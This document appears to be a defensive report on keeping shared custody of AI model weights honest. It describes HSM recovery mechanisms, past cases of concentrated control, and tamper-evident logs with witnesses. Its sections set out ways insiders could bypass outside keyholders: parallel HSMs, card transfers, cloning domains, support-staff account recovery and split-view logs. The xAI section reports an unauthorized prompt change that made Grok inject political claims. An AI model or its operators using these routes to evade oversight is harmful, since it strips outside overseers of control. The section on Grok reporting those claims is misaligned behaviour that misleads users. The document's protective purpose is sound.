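The service can log downloads of the security domain, the start of a recovery, uploads, backups, restorations and role changes. Microsoft says log entries become available within ten minutes, and its sample entry includes the time, the caller's login and the network address. Microsoft recommends alerts for downloads of the security domain. If the outsiders received those alerts directly, they could question an unexpected download the same day.

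But the customer has to switch logging on, and the service saves the logs in the customer's own storage, where the customer can delete them and decide who can read them. In shared custody the customer is normally the lab, so the outsiders would need to receive their own copies as the service produces the logs.

Even complete logs from the original HSM could miss a parallel copy. If lab employees already have the security domain file, a backup and enough private keys, they don't need the original again. They can decrypt the file offline, then upload it to a new HSM and restore the backup there. The new HSM has its own log, so the original's log would show only the first download of the file and a routine backup, perhaps from years earlier. An outsider could look for unfamiliar HSMs in the lab's cloud account, but the employees might have used an account she doesn't know about.

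### Entrust's administrator cards

Entrust makes nShield HSMs, which customers can run on their own premises. Its *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) describes two kinds of smartcard. Operator cards authorize the ordinary use of keys, and administrator cards authorize recovery, replacement and the addition of HSMs. Each set has its own quorum, and no card can belong to both sets. HSMs that share keys form a Security World, which stores the keys in encrypted files on ordinary computers.

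According to Entrust's *Add HSMs to a Security World*, a customer adding an HSM needs a quorum of administrator cards, their passphrases and a copy of the encrypted files, but no operator cards. The new HSM reads the administrator cards and the files itself. The existing HSMs take no part in the process Entrust describes, so they would have nothing to log.

The new HSM still requires a quorum of operator cards to use a key that those cards protect. But by default, people holding a quorum of administrator cards can transfer the key to another set of operator cards, which can have a different quorum. If the five keyholders in the example held the operator cards and two lab employees held enough administrator cards, those two employees could move the wrapping key from the three-of-five set to a single card.

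If the employees did the transfer on the lab's working files, it would replace the encrypted key in those files, and the outsiders would notice when their cards stopped working. If the employees used a copy of the files and a separate HSM, the outsiders' cards would keep working on the original.

Entrust recommends making the quorum more than half the cards in a set. If the quorum is three of five, for example, anyone who holds three cards knows that the other two can't form a quorum, though this applies only to that set. The customer can also require a different number of administrator cards for each operation, so an outsider told that "the administrator quorum is three" should ask how many cards it takes to add an HSM and how many to replace operator cards.

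Replacing the administrator cards doesn't cancel the old ones. They still work with old copies of the encrypted files. Entrust warns that an attacker who also had a current backup could reach keys created after the replacement. The company recommends erasing the old cards immediately.

Since version 13.9, Entrust's software has enabled tamper-evident logging by default in new Security Worlds, and every HSM added to one inherits the setting. The log records when people present cards, but it records the use of a key only if the customer chose this when creating the key. Entrust recommends this for important keys that are used infrequently, such as the wrapping key for a model's weights. A parallel HSM would also log its activity accurately, but the lab would have both the HSM and the log.

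### Cloning domains in Thales Luna HSMs

Thales Luna HSMs hold different keys in separate areas called partitions. Thales' *Domain Planning* explains that a partition can copy its keys only to another partition with the same cloning domain, a secret set when the partition is created. Some models store this secret on a red physical key, or split it across several physical keys so that a quorum of holders must bring theirs. On other models, somebody types the secret as text, and anyone who has seen the text can reuse it. Thales' *Universal Cloning* warns that this text is as sensitive as a password.

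The holders of the red keys consent when a partition joins the domain. After that, a Crypto Officer can clone keys between member partitions, according to Thales' *Domain Planning and Key Cloning*. Outsiders who helped set up a backup HSM might therefore have unknowingly approved the copying of keys that didn't exist yet.

Before firmware version 7.8.0, changing a partition's domain destroyed the keys inside. Customers can now add up to two further domains, which helps them replace an old domain secret or combine groups of HSMs. With the newer firmware, Thales no longer assures customers that a key has never been outside its original domain, only that it has never been outside a domain under the customer's control. If the customer is the lab, it could add a domain whose secret its own employees hold, and Thales' assurance would still be true.

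### Account recovery through a cloud provider's staff

Support staff may be able to let people back into cloud accounts they have lost access to. In Azure, this wouldn't bring back a lost security domain, but whoever regained a Global Administrator's account could appoint an HSM administrator, who could download the domain again under new keys. Support staff would then have helped to open the HSM without handling any of its keys.

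Before restoring the account, the provider's support staff would presumably check that the person asking represented the customer. A request from the lab's leadership would pass that check because it would be genuine. The outsiders are not the customer, so the provider would have no reason to consult them unless a contract required it. If an outside body owned the account instead, the staff would have to confirm that the request came from that body.

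| Way back | Who can start it | Whose consent it needs | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Managed HSM | An HSM administrator, or someone who has the domain file, a backup and a new HSM | A quorum of private-key holders, or nobody else if an administrator has downloaded the domain under his own keys | Downloads and backups in the original's log, if switched on; the restoration only in the new HSM's log |
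| Entrust nShield | Anyone with a spare HSM and the encrypted files | A quorum of administrator cards; under the default settings, no operator cards | A log on the new HSM, and probably nothing on the original |
| Thales Luna | A Crypto Officer | Whoever controls the domains at both ends | Any domain added to the original partition, and whatever the two HSMs log |
| Cloud account recovery | Someone who can show that he acts for the customer | The provider's support staff | The provider's own records, and a role change in the HSM's log if switched on |

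### Destroying the means of recovery

One way to prevent a parallel copy is to give up recovery. Apple reported in 2016 that it had destroyed the administrator cards for its key vault, the hardware security modules (HSMs) that protect its users' backed-up passwords. Once every such card is destroyed, nobody can use one again, even on the chief executive's orders.

If a lab did this with nShield HSMs, it couldn't add more later, so it would have to enrol enough at the start to allow for failures. It also couldn't keep using an HSM after updating its firmware, because the HSM would need a quorum of administrator cards to rejoin the Security World. This would protect the outsiders against a harmful update, but it would also stop the lab from fixing flaws in the firmware.

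The lab could still avoid losing the weights as long as at least one old HSM worked. The keyholders could approve decrypting the data key one last time and wrap it with a new key in a newly built system. They would also set up that system's cards and rules together. If the last old HSM failed before the data key was moved, the weights would be permanently lost.

The outsiders would need to know the system's whole history before relying on the destruction of its administrator cards. Anyone with a forgotten earlier set and the matching files could rebuild everything. The outsiders should therefore attend both the creation of the Security World and the destruction of its cards, and count every set made in between.

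Entrust also lets a customer disable the replacement of operator cards when creating a Security World, and nobody can reverse that decision later. The lab could then use administrator cards to enrol new HSMs and update firmware, but using the wrapping key would still require three of the five operator cards. If three of the five were lost or broken, the lab would permanently lose the wrapping key. In the example, this option is better than destroying the administrator cards because the lab could still replace its hardware.

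If repeated downloads work as Microsoft describes, Azure has no equivalent. Even if the keyholders destroyed all five private keys, an administrator could still download the security domain using new keys.

### Keeping recovery under the same quorum

The lab could instead keep recovery possible by giving each of its five keyholders one recovery key and requiring three of the keys to restore a backup. The lab would then need an outsider's help to restore the system, as it does to decrypt the weights.

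A split-key design allows recovery without separate recovery keys, since the keyholders' shares survive a failure of the lab's machines. Also keeping a complete copy of the wrapping key in a safe would reduce the risk of losing the key, but anyone who could open the safe could use it without the keyholders.

A stricter quorum makes permanent loss more likely. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that each recovery key has a 0.05 chance of being lost before the lab needs it, independently of the others.

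| Holders of recovery keys | Quorum | Outsiders the lab needs | Chance that too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four employees | Two | None | 0.0005 |
| The five keyholders | Three | One | 0.0012 |
| The five keyholders | Four | Two | 0.023 |
| The five keyholders | Five | Three | 0.226 |

Letting any two of four employees recover the key makes losing it only very slightly less likely than requiring three of the five keyholders. But it also lets the lab rebuild the system without the keyholders.

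In an approval-rule design, the lab would lose the wrapping key only if all its HSMs failed as well. If the chance of all of them failing over the same period were 1 in 100, the chance of permanent loss would also be 1 in 100 without recovery keys, and about 1 in 86,000 with three-of-five recovery. The second figure is too optimistic if the keyholders store their keys in the same building or have never tested them. It also doesn't account for all three outsiders refusing to help after a disaster, which would make the loss permanent even if every recovery key survived.

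That risk gives the lab a motive to cheat. An executive who believes a fire or a dispute could destroy the company's most valuable asset may quietly keep an unencrypted copy of the weights. Three-of-five recovery weakens this motive but doesn't remove it, and destroying all means of recovery strengthens it.

Restoring a backup also deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary decryption, because it duplicates the power to decrypt. Before using their recovery keys, the outsiders should find out what happened to the original HSM and who will administer the new one, and read the new one's rules. If the original still exists, one of the outsiders should watch it being erased.

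Azure's procedure brings a quorum of the outsiders' private keys together on one computer, which also decrypts the security domain. Whoever controls that computer could keep a decrypted copy of the domain, and replacing the private keys afterwards wouldn't help, because the domain stays the same. Even for a rehearsal, the outsiders should supply the computer themselves, keep it offline and destroy its storage afterwards.

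## Has nominally shared control been quietly concentrated before?

It has, although none of the cases below involves model weights. In 2016, browser makers found that one company trusted to vouch for websites had secretly bought another. In 2023, a cryptocurrency company that had promised to split its keys among separate machines said all the machines ran in its chief executive's cloud account. In other cases, thieves exploited a weakness in how people approved changes, or somebody changed software or instructions without proper review.

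### Multichain's nodes ran in one person's account

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains (the shared ledgers that record who owns it). Customers deposited assets on one blockchain and received tokens of equal value on another. Multichain held the deposits until someone returned the tokens, so anyone able to release the deposits could take them.

The company said nobody could do this alone. According to CoinMarketCap, the company's documentation described a network of nodes, or computers, that each produced part of the signing key and could sign only together. This was distributed key generation, which avoids a dealer. In the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a customer, the Fantom Foundation, claimed that the user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

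Multichain described something very different in a statement that CryptoSlate's *Multichain halts operations following CEO’s arrest; MULTI plunges 15%* dates to 14 July 2023. A copy on the website of the exchange Binance gives this sequence:

- On 21 May, Chinese police took the chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The team asked the people who operated the nodes for help and learned that they had lost their access. The servers were running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could enter.
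- On 4 June, his family logged into the cloud platform using information saved on his home computer.
- On 7 July, somebody moved customers' assets to unknown addresses. Zhaojun's sister said that the platform had recorded a login from the city of Kunming and a series of transfers.
- On 9 July, she moved the remaining assets to addresses she controlled, to preserve them. Police detained her four days later.

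Splitting the key could not protect the assets from whoever controlled that account. A lab could make the same mistake by giving each of its five keyholders a server in the lab's cloud account. An administrator of the lab's account might be able to reach all five key shares, even if the mathematics behind them was sound.

The Singapore judgment puts the loss on 7 July at more than $127 million, while ForkLog gives $210 million. Nobody has publicly established who took the money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said it could have been an inside job, according to Blockworks' *Multichain's $130M exploit potentially an inside job*. In DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions*, a person familiar with Multichain denied that its team had planned an inside job. Fantom's head, Michael Kong, first suspected that local police were extorting money from Multichain. He later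 said he couldn't rule out that somebody connected with it was responsible.

The court did not settle the question either. It awarded Fantom $2,187,870.55, but Multichain had not defended itself, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account and did not decide whether its allegations were true. Multichain's own statement is better evidence of one-person control because it contradicted what the company had told customers, but it came from staff who had reason to blame an absent chief executive.

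The statement doesn't give the date when the servers came under Zhaojun's account. Multichain announced its arrangement with Fantom in November 2020, so customers may have relied on a false description for more than two and a half years. Fantom Foundation said it had sued to have Multichain wound up and a liquidator appointed, and the court ordered both in May 2025. Law360's *Multichain Foundation Ltd* reports that by November 2025 the liquidators were asking a New York judge to freeze a separate lawsuit concerning $63 million in stolen funds.

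### WoSign secretly bought StartCom

A certificate authority issues the digital certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. Browser makers choose which authorities to trust, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires them to disclose changes of ownership. WoSign, a Chinese authority, bought StartCom, an Israeli one, without disclosing the purchase.

According to Google (2016), StartCom replaced its infrastructure, staff, policies and certificate-issuing systems with WoSign's. StartCom kept its name, and the two companies would still have looked like two separate trusted authorities.

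A technical mistake helped reveal the connection. In August 2016, Gerv, Kathleen and Richard (2016), writing for Mozilla, reported that an application to StartCom could produce a certificate signed by WoSign. They said this should have been impossible even if the two systems were linked. Mozilla then traced the ownership through company registers. On 2 September, Richard Wang replied for WoSign that it and StartCom were "two independent company", one in China and the other in Israel, according to Mozilla's list of problems with WoSign.

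Google concluded that the managers of both companies had tried to mislead the browser makers about the purchase, even after seeing the evidence. The investigation also found that WoSign had deliberately issued improper certificates to get around browser restrictions. The purchase is the clearest case here of management concentrating control and hiding it.

Common ownership also matters when companies vote. In a message about the purchase, Gerv pointed out that three other certificate brands, Symantec, Verisign and Thawte, shared a single vote in their industry forum because one company controlled them. The forum's rules allowed one vote per company. Shared custody could use the same rule to stop two organizations with one owner from filling two of the three outside seats. Organizations would have to disclose changes of ownership, and somebody would have to check company registers, because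 WoSign ignored its duty to disclose.

Mozilla announced its sanctions in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). According to PKI Consortium (2016), Firefox would reject certificates that either company issued after 21 October 2016, and the companies could apply to return after 1 June 2017 if they changed their operations, policies and audits. Apple also restricted WoSign. The browser makers could do this without WoSign's help because they controlled the browsers. Outside keyholders have no such power once a lab has the unencrypted weights. They could withdraw and tell the public, but the lab could keep running the model.

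### Ronin's spare permission

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity, ran a cryptocurrency bridge called Ronin. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approved transactions. Sky Mavis controlled four of them, so it was one signature short, like the lab in the example with five keyholders.

The fifth came from an old permission. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), so many people were using the service in November 2021 that Sky Mavis asked for help from Axie DAO, which was associated with the game and ran another validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission.

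On 23 March 2022, attackers made fraudulent withdrawals from Ronin. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that they got in through a Sky Mavis employee and reached the company's four validators. They could also get Axie DAO's signature from Sky Mavis's systems. The company later confirmed that the signatures on the withdrawals matched those five validators, so anyone checking only the number of signatures would have found nothing wrong.

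The attackers took 173,600 ether, a cryptocurrency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the total at $625 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later (Fortune, 2022), when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

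So for about four months, Sky Mavis's systems could produce five signatures, though its users had reason to believe the limit was four. There is no evidence that the company's managers used the permission to take money, and the FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization. But the attackers could steal the money only because the company already had more power than the division of validators suggested.

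Sky Mavis originally set the quorum at five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network, and a higher number might have delayed withdrawals. After the theft it raised the quorum to eight of nine, so its own four validators would need four others. It also began adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100, and called their small number the root cause. That explanation is incomplete, because more validators would not have helped much if the quorum had stayed at five and Sky Mavis's systems could still have produced five signatures.

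A similar permission could arise in shared custody for good reasons. An outside keyholder going on holiday might let a lab employee approve routine decryptions for her. If she forgets to cancel the permission, the lab can reach three approvals whenever it likes. The system should therefore make every such permission expire automatically and show the other outsiders which ones are active.

### Bybit's signers approved a change they did not see

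Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its customers' assets in a wallet that required three of six signers to approve a transaction, according to Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*. The rule was part of a program stored on the blockchain. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions in Safe{Wallet}, a web tool from another company.

According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security company Sygnia examined the evidence and found that attackers seemed to have taken over the computer of a developer at that supplier. They then altered the website. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* reports that the altered code appeared on the afternoon of 19 February 2025 and took effect about 47 hours later, when Bybit started a routine transfer.

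The signers saw what looked like that transfer, but according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), they were authorizing a change that replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. The attackers could then move the money without the signers. The last of the three to approve, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou, believed he was authorizing an ordinary transfer. Estimates of the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and the FBI again blamed the Lazarus Group.

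NCC Group notes that the attackers targeted the web interface used to manage the wallet, not its system for collecting several signatures. They didn't have to steal any signer's key or persuade anyone to break a rule. The three signers gave real approvals, but all relied on the same website, so one altered page was enough to deceive them. The theory of independent approvers predicts this kind of failure.

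The quorum's second weakness was that three approvals were enough both to move money and to replace the program that counted approvals. If replacing the program had required five signatures, the attackers would have had to deceive two more people. A separate procedure for replacing the program might also have led somebody to ask why a routine transfer needed that procedure.

Bybit's signers had hardware devices for approving transactions, but an expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said they approved this one without checking its full details on the device. Giving each outside keyholder her own device would therefore be enough only if it showed her, in words she could understand, whether she was approving a decryption or a change to the custody configuration, and if she read it every time. Reading it every time gets harder if she receives several requests a week and all of them have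 been harmless so far.

### Changes at Juniper and xAI

At Juniper and xAI, somebody changed a system without the approval the company expected. Neither company had promised to share control with outsiders, so these cases are weaker comparisons for shared custody than the four above.

Juniper's ScreenOS software ran network devices that encrypted traffic between a company's offices, and customers expected that only their own devices could read it. In December 2015, Juniper announced that unknown attackers had added unauthorized code to ScreenOS. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two resulting weaknesses, one that let somebody log in remotely as an administrator and another that let somebody who had only recorded the traffic decrypt it.

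The second weakness came from changing one number. ScreenOS generated the random numbers that encryption needs with a method called Dual EC, which includes a 32-byte constant called Q. Cryptography Engineering (2015) explains that somebody who chooses Q maliciously can predict the generator's later output after seeing about 30 bytes of it. Juniper had used its own Q instead of the standard one from the US National Security Agency. According to The Register (2015), whoever tampered with the software changed only Juniper's Q, and a separate bug in ScreenOS leaked the 30 bytes needed to exploit the change.

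After the change, the devices still encrypted traffic, and nothing in the customers' settings showed that somebody else might be able to read it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues had to analyse the system's random-number and encryption software independently to understand what had happened (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*). Customers also couldn't tell how Juniper had chosen the original constant, so they had to trust that nobody at the company knew a secret that went with it. There is no evidence that anybody did. Outside keyholders should be equally wary if their system's security depends on a number that the lab supplies without explanation.

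The xAI case is the only one from inside an AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, follows a system prompt, which is written instructions the model receives before it answers a user. xAI had a review process for changes to the prompt. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, somebody bypassed that process early on 14 May 2025 and changed the prompt to direct Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

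xAI called the change unauthorized, reversed it, and promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts. It didn't say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Another report, All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*, counts this as the second unauthorized change that xAI had publicly acknowledged.

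The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (July 2025) asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place. It also noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorized modification for Grok's denial of the Holocaust after the May update.

The incident shows that somebody at a frontier lab was able to bypass an internal review on a live product. The same person may not have been able to decrypt Grok's weights, because the rules protecting a model's weights are much harder to change than a prompt. It was also the company itself that called the change "unauthorized". Without the name of the person who made it or an outside investigation, the public can't tell whether an employee acted alone or followed a manager's instruction.

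The prompt change became public quickly because it affected Grok's public answers. But if an administrator bypassed a review to decrypt a model's weights, users would see no difference.

### Outside thieves and company managers

Distinguishing the people who concentrated control from those who later used it helps in judging whether a lab's leadership might regain control.

At WoSign, management created the opportunity and used it, and Google found that it also misled the browser makers. At Multichain, the evidence suggests that the chief executive controlled all the nodes, but it doesn't show that he or anyone else in management took the money. Sky Mavis and Axie DAO created the Ronin permission openly between themselves for an ordinary reason, and outsiders exploited it. At Bybit, outsiders both created the opportunity and used it. The evidence on Juniper and xAI doesn't identify the people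 responsible.

| Case | Promised control | Real control | How long it lasted and how it came out | Loss | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multichain | Several nodes had to sign together | The chief executive's cloud account ran all the nodes | Perhaps since 2020; the company disclosed it in July 2023, after his arrest and the loss | At least $127 million | Management for the arrangement; unknown for the transfers |
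| WoSign and StartCom | Two independent authorities | WoSign owned StartCom, which used its systems | Until 2016; a wrongly signed certificate and company registers exposed it | Browsers' trust; no sum given | Management |
| Ronin | Five of nine validators, four of them Sky Mavis's | Sky Mavis's systems could produce five signatures | About four months; a user's withdrawal failed six days after the theft | About $625 million | Outside thieves |
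| Bybit | Three of six signers | The attackers, once the signers had approved a new wallet program | Altered website for two days; the theft exposed it | $1.4 to $1.5 billion | Outside thieves |
| Juniper | Only the customer's devices could read the traffic | Whoever chose the new constant could read it too | Until December 2015, when Juniper announced it | Confidential traffic; no sum given | Unknown attackers |
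| xAI | Prompt changes needed review | Somebody could bypass the review | Users noticed Grok's answers; xAI explained within two days | Harm to users' trust; no sum given | An unnamed person or persons |

There is one clear example of managers secretly concentrating control and lying about it, and one in which managers appear to have concentrated control without telling their customers. That is little evidence of how often a lab's leaders would try it. The thefts are still relevant because an executive could use the same weaknesses with less effort. The attackers at Ronin had to break into Sky Mavis, but its managers could have told an engineer to use the permission. At Bybit, outsiders had to alter another company's website, but a lab's administrators would normally already control the keyholders' screens.

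### How far six cases can be generalized

These six publicly known failures can't show how often shared control fails, because nobody has a list of all the organizations that use it. Six failures would mean a rate of 10 percent among 60 organizations and 0.01 percent among 60,000. The total number of failures is also unknown, because someone who gains sole control and never uses it may leave nothing for outsiders to notice.

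Half of the cases come from cryptocurrency, where a thief can turn stolen access into money within minutes. DL News reports that bridges alone lost $1.8 billion to hacks in 2022. Such losses attract far more attention than a changed setting at a company that has lost nothing. A lab's leaders, by contrast, could gain from secretly using the model for months, without moving anything a customer would miss. The cryptocurrency cases may therefore overstate how often outsiders attack a quorum and understate how often insiders bypass one.

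Two more recent thefts don't belong in the table on the evidence reported here, because the size of a theft doesn't show whether a quorum failed. PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026) reports that Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency service, lost up to $280 million in April 2026 in an attack with suspected links to North Korea. Marquez's *Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the United States is seeking $1.1 billion in USDC linked to a hack of Binance.

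A designer can learn from these failures without knowing how common they are. Multichain's account shows that one person can control all the nodes that a key is split among. Ronin and Bybit show that an attacker can meet a quorum with valid signatures. An auditor who checked only that every withdrawal had enough signatures would have passed the fraudulent ones too. For a lab's weights, the auditor would also need to find out who ran each keyholder's equipment, who could sign on the keyholder's behalf, and what the keyholder saw on screen when approving.

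In these cases, having a key share or a seat in the quorum was not enough for people to notice that their approval had stopped mattering. At Ronin, a customer found the theft before any of the nine validators' operators reported it. The Multichain team said it learned who controlled its servers only after police had taken the chief executive away. StartCom's customers kept receiving certificates, and Bybit's signers believed they had done their job.

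## How can a change be recorded so that it cannot be hidden?

Companies usually look for misuse in an audit log, a file in which a computer system records important actions. The log deters engineers who can't edit it. But the administrators who could briefly lower the quorum usually run the logging too, so they could delete every record of the change.

Some companies send their logs to "write only" hardware, which accepts new lines but doesn't change old ones. Crosby and Wallach argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this is secure only if the hardware operates correctly. At the lab, the same administrators whose changes are being logged would install and repair that hardware.

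Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. Auditors can challenge the logger to prove that an entry is still there and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. This protects entries made before the logger became dishonest. Nobody knows when that will happen, so the outsiders in the example should start checking on the day the shared arrangement begins. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new entries a second, so speed is no obstacle.

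### From a hash chain to a signed head

The proofs rely on hashes. A hash is a short number, typically 32 bytes, that a program calculates from a file of any size. Any change to the file gives a different hash. The code measurements used in attestation are hashes.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the administrators of a 200-entry log rewrite entry 50, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 51. They can fix this by rewriting every later entry, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. So a hash chain that only the lab has is no safer than an ordinary file. It becomes useful once an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash, because the rewritten chain will end in a different hash.

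But to check one old entry against that hash, she needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, a program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, leaving four hashes, then two, then one, which is called the head. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, a change to any entry changes the hashes above it, up to and including the head.

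An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3 of 8, the lab sends the outsider three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. She hashes entry 3 herself and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the head, entry 3 is in the log exactly as she has it.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose she saved the head when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The lab sends her the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She combines it with her old head and should get the new head. If the lab had changed entry 3 in the meantime, the two would not match.

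The operator also signs each head along with the number of entries, and Google calls the result a signed tree head. If the lab later produces a log that conflicts with a head it signed, the outsider can prove to anyone that the lab altered the log.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of one million entries, a proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A custody log might have a few hundred entries. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, 400 entries take up 4 megabytes, so every keyholder can store the whole log and recalculate the head herself. Short proofs are still useful for an HSM, which has little memory and shouldn't have to read the whole log.

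### Two versions of the same log

These checks are of little use if the lab can show different logs to different people, which engineers call a split view. Suppose the lab has persuaded one outsider to approve a lower quorum and wants to hide this from the other two. It could give its HSM a log with the new entry and give those two outsiders a log without it. Both logs would have correct hashes and the lab's signature.

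The lab could never merge the two versions, because no consistency proof leads from one to the other. It would have to keep the two outsiders on their version indefinitely, and a single telephone call to compare heads could expose it. But people forget to make such calls. Sigsum, a project that develops transparency logs, therefore has independent witnesses check the log as it grows. The specification *tlog witness* describes the exchange:

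1. The log sends a witness its new head and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks that the new head extends the last one it saw from that log.
3. If so, the witness signs the new head, adds the time, and returns it.
4. The log attaches the signature to the head, and anyone can check it later without a network connection.

A witness has to store only the log's latest head and doesn't need to see the entries, so universities or rival labs could serve as witnesses without learning the lab's secrets. A related specification, *tlog cosignature*, lets anyone who relies on the log require signatures from a quorum of witnesses.

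One witness's signature is weak evidence because it shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, according to a message on Sigsum's mailing list. Another message to Sigsum says a split view could survive if two users of a log rely on entirely different witnesses, since the log can show each set of witnesses a different version. The HSM and the outsiders should therefore use the same list of witnesses, and the list should be part of the custody configuration.

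The number of signatures required also matters. Suppose the five keyholders act as the witnesses, and the two who are lab employees will sign anything. If each head needs three signatures, the lab can get outsider 1 to sign one version and outsider 2 to sign the other. Both versions then have enough signatures, even though both outsiders have followed the rules. If each head needs four signatures, each version needs two outsiders. There are only three outsiders, so at least one would have to sign both versions, and an honest one would refuse.

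In general, with n witnesses, of whom f may be dishonest, the required number must exceed (n + f)/2. Here that is 3.5, so the lab needs four. However, the log could stop growing if two outsiders are unreachable. Adding witnesses who have no other role in the arrangement would make that less likely.

Someone who stole a witness's signing key could help the lab maintain a split view. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* warns that misuse of a witness's key is much harder to detect than misuse of the log's own key, because witnesses keep no history of the heads they have signed. One project protects the key with custom hardware. A custody witness could also save every head it signs, since there would be few of them.

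Mih (2026) proposes a format for a log like the lab's, in which the party that makes the entries also runs the log and sends signed heads to outside witnesses. The proposal is an individual's draft for the IETF, an internet standards body, which has not adopted it as a standard.

### What a custody entry should contain

A log can prove that nobody has altered an entry, but this helps only if the entry contains what a keyholder needs to know. Each entry should state the full custody configuration that will apply after the change, so that readers don't have to work out the current state from years of small edits.

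| Field | What it contains | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | Names, employers and public keys | An employee in an outsider's seat, or a substituted public key |
| Quorum | The numbers required for decryption, configuration changes and recovery | A lower threshold, or an easier route through recovery |
| Rules | Who may approve what, the list of witnesses, and any permission to sign for somebody else, with its expiry date | A forgotten permission like the one at Ronin |
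| Enrolled devices | Every HSM, including backups, with its public keys | A second HSM that could use the wrapping key |
| Code measurements | The approved firmware and loading programs | New code that ignores the quorum, or an old version with a known flaw |
| Key commitments | The published commitments that fix the key and its shares, if the key is split | A changed key, or shares made for a lower quorum |
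| Reason | Why the change is necessary | A reason that doesn't match what has changed |
| Effective date | When devices may adopt the change | A shortened waiting period |
| Signatures | Approvals that satisfy the rules in the previous entry | A change that nobody was entitled to make |

Suppose outsider 2 resigns. Entry 41 names her successor and the successor's employer, lists the same devices and code as entry 40, and takes effect in two weeks. If the key is split, the entry also lists new commitments, except for the first, which stays the same. The people authorized by entry 40 to approve a replacement sign entry 41. Any keyholder can compare the two entries line by line.

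The first entry cannot be checked against earlier rules, and later checks depend on it, so all five keyholders should attend the setup and sign that entry together.

Labs have good reasons not to publish all of this. A list of HSMs helps a thief, and publicity could expose keyholders to bribery or threats. The lab could put only a hash of each entry in a public log and give the keyholders the full text. The hash should cover a random number as well as the entry, because otherwise somebody could hash every plausible quorum or keyholder list until one matched.

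A valid log entry can still contain a lie. If the lab gives "hardware failure" as its reason for enrolling a new HSM, the log will preserve that statement permanently, whether or not the old HSM failed.

### Daily rotations and changes of authority

A lab that rotated its keys every day, as AWS does, and logged each rotation would make 365 entries a year. If it also logged 20 updates to approved code and two changes to its keyholders or quorum each year, it would have 1,935 entries after five years. Only ten, about one in 190, would concern keyholders or the quorum. An outsider who received an alert for every entry would soon stop reading the alerts.

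The lab should therefore log routine rotations separately, or at least label them so that software can filter them out. The administrators mustn't choose the labels, since they could label a lower quorum as a rotation. The HSM can instead classify each entry by comparing it with the previous one. If only the key and its commitments differ, the entry is a rotation. Any difference in the keyholders, quorum, rules, devices or code is a change of authority, which requires the stricter approvals and a separate alert.

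The outsiders' software should automatically check even a rotation of a split key, because the new shares could have a lower quorum than the one recorded in the entry. It can do this by testing the commitments, so nobody has to read them.

Code updates belong with the changes of authority because new code can ignore every other field. Twenty code updates a year would be tedious to review, so the outsiders may want to list changes to keyholders and the quorum separately. The lab should also publish a freshly signed head every day, even when nothing has changed, so that outsiders can tell a month without changes from one in which the lab stopped updating the log.

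### What Certificate Transparency caught

Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates, is the best evidence that such logs can expose powerful companies. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues report in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that the logs have grown to more than 10 billion certificates, and credit them with compelling certificate authorities to follow industry rules or risk losing browsers' trust.

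In 2015, Google questioned Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, about an improper certificate for google.com. Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organizations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more, using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec investigated again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

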